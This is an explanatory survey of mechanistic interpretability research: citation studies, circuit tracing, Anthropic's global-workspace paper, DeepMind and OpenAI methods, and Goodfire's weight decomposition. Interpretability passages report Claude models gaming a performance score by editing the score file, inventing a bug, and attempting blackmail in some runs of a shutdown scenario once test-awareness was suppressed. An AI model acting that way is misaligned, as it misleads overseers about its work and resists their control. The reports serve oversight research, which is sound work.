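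The number of submissions has probably grown faster than the amount of research. The share with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six submissions. The chairs, who are specialists in the subject, could not understand many abstracts after three readings. They rejected 59 submissions before review because of incomprehensible abstracts or invented references.

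The workshop chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated prose. Its results are based on writing style, so they don't show whether AI also did the research. Over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. A count of accepted papers should therefore be less inflated than a count of submissions, but some reviews were also AI-generated, which may have raised scores. Among 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had both a human-written and an AI-generated review, the AI-generated reviews scored 1.38 points higher on average.

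A rule change may have added to the growth. In 2024 the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In their 2026 call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they welcomed papers already accepted at ICML and papers under review at NeurIPS. The same paper can now count towards both the workshop's total and a conference's, so adding the totals would count it twice. The chairs do not break down submissions by institution, so their figures show the field's growth but not who is responsible for it.

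### Are company papers more influential?

These totals count every paper equally, however little it is used, so influence is usually measured by citations. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) uses citations to test a common complaint that interpretability research has little effect on the rest of language processing. It analyses a network of 185,384 papers, made up of those from the two main language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. It defines interpretability broadly, including studies of how models behave as well as studies of their internals.

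A few famous papers can distort an average, so Mosbach and colleagues compared pairs of papers from the same year, one on interpretability and one on another topic, and measured how often the interpretability paper had more citations. In 2023, it did in 57.1% of pairs with machine translation papers, where 50% would mean no difference. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from research on other topics.

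Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper, according to the citation database the researchers used. The researchers also surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom thought recent progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but still possible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did. They may know the subject better, or they may have been judging it by its average paper while the others had its best papers in mind.

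Mosbach and colleagues did not compare companies with universities, and the evidence on that comes from AI research in general. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

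Industry-funded researchers cite each other only about 2% more often than they cite other work, which is too little to explain a threefold difference. Companies may choose to fund people who were already successful, in which case the money did not cause the citations. The study classifies papers by the funders that authors acknowledge, not by their employers, and it omits NeurIPS because the database did not cover it. It therefore can't show whether an interpretability paper from Anthropic has more influence than one from a university.

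Counting only highly cited articles can also move a university ahead of a company. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of AI safety articles worldwide, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford as the largest producers, but Carnegie Mellon ranks first for highly cited articles.

### Work outside journals and conferences

Academic databases contain only a small part of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications from 2024. The one-day workshop in July of that year accepted four times as many papers. *Mechanist* (2026), which includes a searchable map of the field, points out that papers often use different names for closely related mechanisms, so a keyword search can miss relevant work even when the database contains it.

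The most serious gap in the counts is research that companies publish only on their own websites. Two 2023 papers made sparse autoencoders popular, and the conference classification of 55,794 papers includes Cunningham's but not the more influential one from Anthropic.

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their citation network, which may miss influential posts by Anthropic and on LessWrong. Their survey partly made up for this, because respondents could name anything that had influenced them, and some named such posts. Companies may also be publishing less at conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of conference papers with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that large technology companies may be turning to their own channels.

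Counts of what companies publish on their websites are hard to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) counted research on all subjects and found 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. The OpenAI and Anthropic items are blog posts, going back to 2016 and 2021 respectively, while the Google DeepMind items are papers in an index that starts in 2023. The author warns that a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems to have a higher standard for posts than Anthropic does.

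Publication counts miss research that is never published. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might keep safety work private because it could help competitors, because it could matter to national security, or because nobody had time to write it up. They consider mechanistic interpretability relatively safe to publish, unlike research on defending models against attack, which could help the attackers. Secrecy may therefore distort counts of interpretability research less than counts of other safety research, although a company would still have reason to hide a method that made its models more capable.

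## What can the large AI laboratories do that others cannot?

A large laboratory can examine and alter the internals of its most capable models, even before anyone outside has used them. This access is decisive for findings about those models. It matters much less for inventing methods, because most of the methods the laboratories have published also work on open-weight models.

### Where the advantage comes from

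Large AI laboratories have access to the parameters of their own models. An Anthropic researcher can stop Claude partway through a prompt, record its activations, change some of them and let the calculation continue. The researcher can also compare the Claude that customers use with the version from before post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting network into an assistant. Staff can search the training data for the source of an odd behaviour, or train a copy of the model differently and see whether the behaviour goes away.

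Computing power matters because the auxiliary networks can be very large. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They warn that this takes a lot of money and effort upfront, although researchers can then reuse the network on any number of prompts.

Large laboratories can also study a model before its release. If their researchers find something worrying, colleagues can retrain the model or delay the release. Outside researchers usually get access to the model when customers do.

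### How does circuit tracing work?

Sparse autoencoders can list the features that are active inside a model, but they don't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's circuit tracing is meant to trace these links. The main obstacle is the ordinary layers of neurons, whose polysemantic neurons make the weights hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues replaced these layers with an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder.

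A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it predicts what a layer of neurons will output. "Cross-layer" means that a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

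where each D is a table of learned weights. Training narrows the gap between ŷ(ℓ) and the layer's real output, and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once.

The replacement model is the original model with its neuron layers swapped out. On an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, in which the original was at least 80% confident, but the gap is still wide. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

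To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match can't show that the two models reach the output in the same way.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected replacement at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

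A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

which is the activation of s multiplied by the weight that connects it to t. Because attention is fixed, the total input to a feature is just the sum of its incoming edges, and researchers can read off how much each earlier feature contributed.

One of their examples is an invented acronym. After "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model writes "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying their first letter, and those features lead to one for saying "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects the model's attention, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

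The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain, and a researcher has to group and name them by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as predicted. They found broad agreement, with some deviations.

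A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its best-known experiment tests how the model writes rhymes. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The words in the middle of the line changed too, so the model must have been using the planned word to choose them.

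The published examples are the cases where the method worked. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight. That rate is high enough to discover that a model can plan ahead, but too low for a laboratory to rely on the method to explain a particular behaviour it is worried about.

### The 2026 workspace paper

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked whether Claude keeps the ideas it is reasoning with in a special format. They took the question from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when a small shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

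Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activations that dispose the model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations h(ℓ) would alter the activations at the end of the network, at the same position in the text and at every later one. Mathematicians call the resulting table of effects a Jacobian. The researchers average it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to get J(ℓ), which removes effects that are peculiar to one context. They then score every token in the vocabulary:

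scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into words, and "norm" rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring words are the lens's output for that layer.

Two older methods work similarly. The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ) and applies W directly, which works well only in later layers. The tuned lens uses a table trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

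Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations they can build from a few of these word directions. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The J-space is mostly noise in the first third of the network. In the middle layers, it contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it just contains the next word.

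The researchers swapped these words to test whether Claude uses them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

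A different direction for "spider" might have worked just as well, so they ran a control. They found a direction for each concept without the lens, using a probe, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the probe's variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part and also prevented the J-space from changing, the answer changed in 6%. This is strong evidence that the J-space matters for this kind of reasoning, stronger than the spider example alone.

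The evidence for broadcasting is more mixed. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the same edit produced the correct answer for China each time. Across all 192 trials, however, swaps succeeded in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because Claude represents small numbers differently.

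Much of what Claude does seems to bypass the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

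Some of the experiments required access that only Anthropic has. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, compares Claude before and after post-training. In the example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. After post-training, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the message, whereas before post-training they appear only once the model starts to reply. The researchers infer that post-training gives the J-space an assistant's point of view.

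They also interrupted transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on those reflections. When they tested it without asking for reflection, its dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second benchmark, removing 63 such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

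In the most disputed experiment, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant in a fictional scenario and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test, though it still did not attempt blackmail in the great majority of runs.

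Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, thinks this result may have a simpler explanation. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he points out that removing the direction for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write that word. Once a model has written that a scenario is fictional, its own text influences what it does next, so the experiment may have worked more by changing which words the model wrote than by changing what it believed. He still expects some real effect. He finds the experiments on unspoken steps like "spider" much more convincing, because the model answers in a single step without writing anything first.

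### Using interpretability before a release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 document describing how the company tested the model, includes a case that arose during training. Training had rewarded the model for a wrong answer to a maths problem, and the model would sometimes work out a different answer but keep writing the wrong one, going back and forth in apparent distress. Anthropic's researchers examined these episodes with sparse autoencoders and found that features related to panic and anxiety were active. This analysis required access to the training run. The finding is a correlation, though, and the model's text already sounded distressed, so the features added less information than they would have if the text had been calm.

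The Jacobian lens gave more surprising readings on transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. In another, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception.

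Gurnee and colleagues published these readings in July and don't report that they affected the decision to release Opus 4.6. The readings show what an auditor could learn, but they aren't evidence that interpretability made the model safer. The researchers also warn that a bad habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, just as writing Spanish does. A plan might also go unnoticed if no single token names it.

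### Google DeepMind and the argument over aims

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In their December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues argued that researchers should work on measurable safety tasks and try the simplest method first. They should build something more elaborate only if simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or training a probe, aren't enough.

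They had changed their minds for several reasons, including their own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, whereas earlier work had relied on toy examples. Another reason was their view that a partial explanation of a network is hard to judge on its own terms, because one that covers 70% of a behaviour might be nearly finished or might be missing the part that matters. It is easier to tell whether a method helps with a task.

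Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to debugging, where a programmer who knows why a program fails can fix the cause, but one who only tries changes until the tests pass may leave the fault in place. He also worries that techniques chosen because they work on current models will stop working on very different future ones. He thinks the ambitious programme is making measurable progress, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the network's real computation more closely.

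They disagree partly about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. If it is a few years away, a complete theory may come too late to be useful, and a modest tool that works now is worth more. Gao's argument is stronger if no current task resembles the worst failures. Neither side can settle this by experiment yet, because the models they are most worried about don't exist.

The laboratories' positions in this disagreement overlap. Nanda wrote part of a joint 2025 report on circuit tracing with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, in which they urged researchers to spend more effort learning about models with existing tools (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, Neuronpedia). In his review of the workspace paper, Nanda called its scientific claim, that models have a kind of working memory, by far the most interesting. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing Gemini,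 mainly for suggesting explanations that someone must then check by other means.

Google DeepMind's largest contribution to other people's fundamental research is probably Gemma Scope. The first release, in July 2024, contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. They covered every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and selected layers of the 27-billion version. Training them took about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion model, and the team stored about 20 petabytes of activations. Few universities could have paid for that much computation and storage.

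Google DeepMind continued to release tools for ambitious interpretability research after its own team stopped making that research its main aim. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds transcoders, so outsiders can trace circuits as well as look up features.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

OpenAI tried training networks to be easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and his colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. In an ordinary network, a neuron may be linked to thousands of others, and anyone tracing a computation has to work out which of those links matter.

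They gave the models simple Python programming tasks. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers deleted as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on the task, which left a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections.

The circuit is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when the researchers disable the rest of the network, and the network fails at it when they remove the circuit. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary, which is true of few circuits in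 ordinary models.

Across the researchers' tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For more complicated behaviour, such as tracking a variable's type, the researchers could explain only part of what the model did.

Making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but a less capable model. A larger network improves the trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Gao told MIT Technology Review that the models were at best about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

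These sparse models are useful for study, as fruit flies are in biology, but they could not replace commercial models. The researchers also have preliminary results from linking a readable sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changes to the first produce corresponding changes in the second. If this works for large models, it could help explain them without replacing them.

### What the laboratories share and what they keep

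All three laboratories publish methods more freely than models. For circuit tracing, Anthropic published instructions for training transcoders and the code for its interactive graphs. It later released a library, written by two of its fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, that builds the graphs for open-weight models. With the workspace paper, Anthropic released the lens code and the prompts from the experiments, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models.

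Anthropic has not released Claude's parameters, and without them a transcoder trained on Claude would be of little use to anyone else. Readers can browse the lens readings that Gurnee and colleagues chose to publish, but they can't apply the lens to their own Claude prompts or tell how often it gives misleading readings in Claude. Nanda expects many false positives and would like the rate measured.

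Google DeepMind shares more because it has two families of models. It releases Gemma's parameters and tools for studying them, but keeps Gemini's parameters private. OpenAI released code and a model from its work on sparse networks, and had earlier released the results of its 2023 project to label GPT-2's neurons, but both projects concern small models. Others can use what each laboratory shares to repeat a method, but can seldom use it to check a claim about the laboratory's best model.

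### Do these results need a frontier model?

OpenAI's sparse models and Gemma Scope mainly required computing power and skilled staff, not access to frontier models. The claim that such access is necessary therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's two programmes, both of which other researchers have tried to reproduce.

Attempts to replicate circuit tracing have gone fairly well. EleutherAI wrote its own software for attribution graphs, and Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, built another version for internal use. Lindsey and colleagues, who include researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode, report that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings on much smaller models. For example, given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 first activates features for Texas and then features that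 promote the output "Austin". It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Work on small models revealed faults in the method as well. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show features that each handle particular combinations of numbers, as in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. The same could be happening in Claude, and outsiders have no way to check.

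For the workspace paper, Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, who were working with him through the MATS training programme, he repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model. He considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results vary a good deal:

| Result in Claude | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a word direction changes what the model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
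| The model can hold a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| Concepts appear in English while the model works in another language | Replicated |
| Swapping an unspoken step changes the final answer | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| The lens shows planned rhymes | Failed |
| The lens shows the steps of a sum in order | Failed |
| The layers fall into three distinct regions | Similar but less clean, with four or five overlapping bands |

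The fourth row fits Anthropic's account least well. In Claude, changing "spider" took effect in earlier layers than changing "8", which suggests that the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. If swapping the answer always works better, the model may not be reasoning in steps. France and Paris, for example, might simply have similar directions. Nanda's explanation is that Qwen could only answer questions too easy to need two steps.

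According to the newsletter *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the layers of open-weight models show no clear division into three regions, even with Anthropic's own code. Nanda is more favourable, but he also found the boundaries blurred. The three regions may be specific to Claude.

The failures don't settle whether frontier access is necessary. Nanda says they could have happened because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Anthropic's figures give some support to the second explanation, since swaps worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in Anthropic's larger models. If a behaviour appears only in very capable models, researchers without access to such models can't study it.

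Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was for circuit tracing. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging over ten passages worked almost as well as averaging over a thousand. Nanda's team used 25, and also built a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end chips. A university group could afford that, so it could apply the method to the largest open-weight models.

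Nanda's team even made one discovery in Qwen that would have been difficult to make in Claude. The lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. The team noticed that tokens for "what does this mean" appeared when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognises the joke, but when the researchers suppressed those tokens, it could miss the pun and list the health benefits of eggs instead. The result is preliminary, and the researchers chose the prompts by hand. If it holds up, the lens can reveal what a model is about to do as well as which concepts it is representing.

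## What do specialised companies add?

Specialised companies give researchers the money and time to study neural networks without having to train a frontier model. Goodfire, the most prominent of them, has two main programmes of fundamental research, one on breaking a network's weights into simple pieces and the other on the curved shapes that concepts form in its activations. Both have produced new methods. However, the best results on weights come from a language model far smaller than any in commercial use, and the research on shapes builds on earlier work at Anthropic and universities.

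### Who founded Goodfire, and who pays for it?

Goodfire has three founders. Eric Ho, the chief executive, previously founded the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam was the founding engineer. Tom McGrath had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Goodfire announced its first $7 million of investment in 2024. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

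Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). This was reportedly Anthropic's first investment in another start-up (PYMNTS, *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*). Goodfire raised a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). Goodfire has reproduced some of Anthropic's research, including circuit tracing, but Anthropic's stake means that Goodfire is not a fully independent check on that research.

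Much of what Goodfire contributes depends on skills its researchers learned at the other kinds of institution that do this work. McGrath and Nick Cammarata came from large laboratories. Atticus Geiger, who helped introduce activation patching, came from academic research on language. Lee Sharkey, who worked on one of the two papers that popularised sparse autoencoders, came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goodfire also employs professors on leave from their universities and has run a fellowship programme since October 2025.

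### What does Goodfire call fundamental?

By 19 June 2026, Goodfire had listed 18 items for the year on its research page. It labelled nine of them fundamental and eight applied, and left one unlabelled. Six of the nine fundamental items belong to the two main programmes. Four are posts about the geometry of representations, and the other two are a paper on decomposing weights and its summary. The remaining three are the paper on hallucinations, an item on why larger models learn more, and one on a technique for pooling information across a sequence.

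Five of the applied items are about finding or preventing unwanted behaviour in language models, such as acting differently when a model suspects it is being tested. The other three are about genetics, Alzheimer's disease and new materials. Goodfire labelled roughly two-thirds of its 16 items for 2025 as fundamental, so the share of applied work has since grown, though the numbers are small.

### How does parameter decomposition work?

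Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple pieces, each of which ideally does one job. The approach began at Apollo Research with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, then left for Goodfire (Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, 2025). The second version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), appeared under Goodfire's name, but two of the three researchers had done most of the work at Apollo.

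The method addresses a weakness of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Both describe a network's activations using a second network with a different structure, so their features are hard to relate to the original network's weights. Someone who wants to correct a fault by editing the weights may not know which ones to change.

In the latest version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model for the first time. Four of the eight authors work at Goodfire, three took part through MATS and one is independent. They write each table of weights W as a sum of pieces:

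W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each U and V is a list of numbers that represents a direction. When activations h reach a piece, it measures how far they point along V and writes that amount of U into the network:

output of piece c = (V_c · h) U_c

For example, one piece in their model responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and produces a signal that affects the prediction of the next character. The table can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

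Any table of weights can be split up like this in countless ways. The researchers look for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces at a time. For instance, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France should not need the pieces involved in that fact to complete a sentence about the colour of the sky. A second network predicts how much each piece matters for a given input, as a score g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing the piece completely or partly should not change the output, whereas a piece with a score of 1 has to stay.

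They train the pieces and the second network together, with an objective that adds up five penalties:

| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Adversarial error | Changes in the output when the most damaging combination of unimportant pieces is missing |
| Random error | Changes in the output when a random combination of unimportant pieces is missing |
| Importance | Relying on many pieces for one input |
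| Frequency | Pieces that matter for many inputs, since they may be doing several jobs |
| Remainder | Weights that the pieces fail to account for |

The adversarial penalty is the main advance on the 2025 version, which tried only random combinations of pieces. To see why combinations matter, suppose the researchers invented a separate piece for every sentence in the training data, and each piece gave the right output for its own sentence. For any sentence, they could remove all the other pieces at once and still get a perfect result, but they would have built a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Putting some of the other pieces back would reveal the problem, because those pieces would interfere with the output. The researchers therefore require the output to stay nearly the same whichever unimportant pieces are present. They can't test every combination, so they use an optimiser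 to search for the one that changes the output most.

### What did it find in a small model?

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They split its 24 tables of weights into about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. When they kept only the important pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. That is a large loss, but they compare it with a similar loss from a sparse autoencoder that replaced only a single layer of GPT-4, whereas their method replaced nearly the whole network. The comparison is rough, because the two models may not have been trained equally efficiently.

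Some of the pieces belong to attention layers, which other methods have struggled to break up. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a computation can be spread over several. In the decomposition, pairs of pieces span multiple heads and together direct attention to the previous word. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can't easily show this.

In one experiment, researchers traced how the model continues "The princess lost". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six pieces of the model that together could produce this answer without the rest. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

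The six pieces only partly explain the prediction. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to put the other pieces back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces favour "her" but do not hold back other parts of the network that favour different words. A fuller account needed 150 pieces, and in the same kind of test the probability fell only to 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of those 150 pieces appeared again at the same positions, but the ones that represent femaleness did not.

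This result raises doubts about much other research on circuits. Researchers often call a small circuit an explanation because it does the task when they disable the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many such circuits would fail an adversarial test, as their six pieces did. Their own decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but after 160 steps the output is badly wrong too. They don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, because an optimiser can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice. They also admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

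The researchers also edited by hand the direction that the emoticon piece writes, so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This shows that the piece has the effect they expected. However, the edit was a worse way to change the model than ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples, which had fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked emoticons because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to them.

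### How far has the method scaled?

In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the researchers called their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The evidence for this is weak, because in the October 2026 version of the paper, the largest model they had decomposed was still the one with 67 million parameters. The smallest Gemma 3 model, for which Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders, is four times as large.

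In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a rival team compares Goodfire's method with its own on other models, GPT-2 Small and two larger ones. In the larger models, the pieces from Goodfire's method scored close to chance on a test of whether their behaviour was interpretable, even when the team ignored cases in which a piece was only slightly important. This unfavourable result is the most direct evidence so far on how the method scales, but it is not conclusive, because a team promoting an alternative has less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully.

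Another obstacle is that decomposing a large model takes a vast amount of computation, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They propose decomposing only the parts that handle inputs of interest and leaving one large piece to handle everything else. In a small transformer, they used this method to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. If the technique works on large models, a researcher could investigate one behaviour without decomposing the whole network.

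The method also has a limit that more computing power won't remove. It separates two mechanisms by finding inputs that need one but not the other. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that the method would therefore have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that a model uses on every word.

### What shapes do concepts form?

Goodfire's second programme starts from the observation that some concepts form curves or surfaces in a network's activations, rather than straight directions. Researchers call these shapes manifolds. The months of the year form a loop, with December next to January, while temperatures form a curve and colours a surface.

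Other researchers discovered these shapes before Goodfire worked on them. They had already found loops representing days and months, and at Anthropic, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had studied the geometry of a counting task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In that task, a language model counts the characters it has written since the last line break to determine when to start a new line. Goodfire has contributed by testing what these shapes do, working out why sparse autoencoders tend to miss them, and using them in training.

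Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows why the shape matters with a simple experiment. The researchers trained a network to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. The activations for the car's positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points on the curve, the activations passed through regions the network doesn't normally use, and the image became garbled. Some straight lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the corresponding position.

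Ordinary steering also moves activations in a straight line, which may be one reason it sometimes makes language models incoherent. Goodfire's researchers and their academic colleagues tested this idea further in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues). Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) summarises the research and reports that following the curve changed behaviour more cleanly than ordinary steering did.

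### Why do sparse autoencoders miss the shapes?

A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sum of a few straight directions. This can work for a curved concept if a small group of features acts as coordinates for the whole curve, as latitude and longitude do for the surface of the Earth. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this "capture". They proved that it can happen under certain conditions and then tested whether it does.

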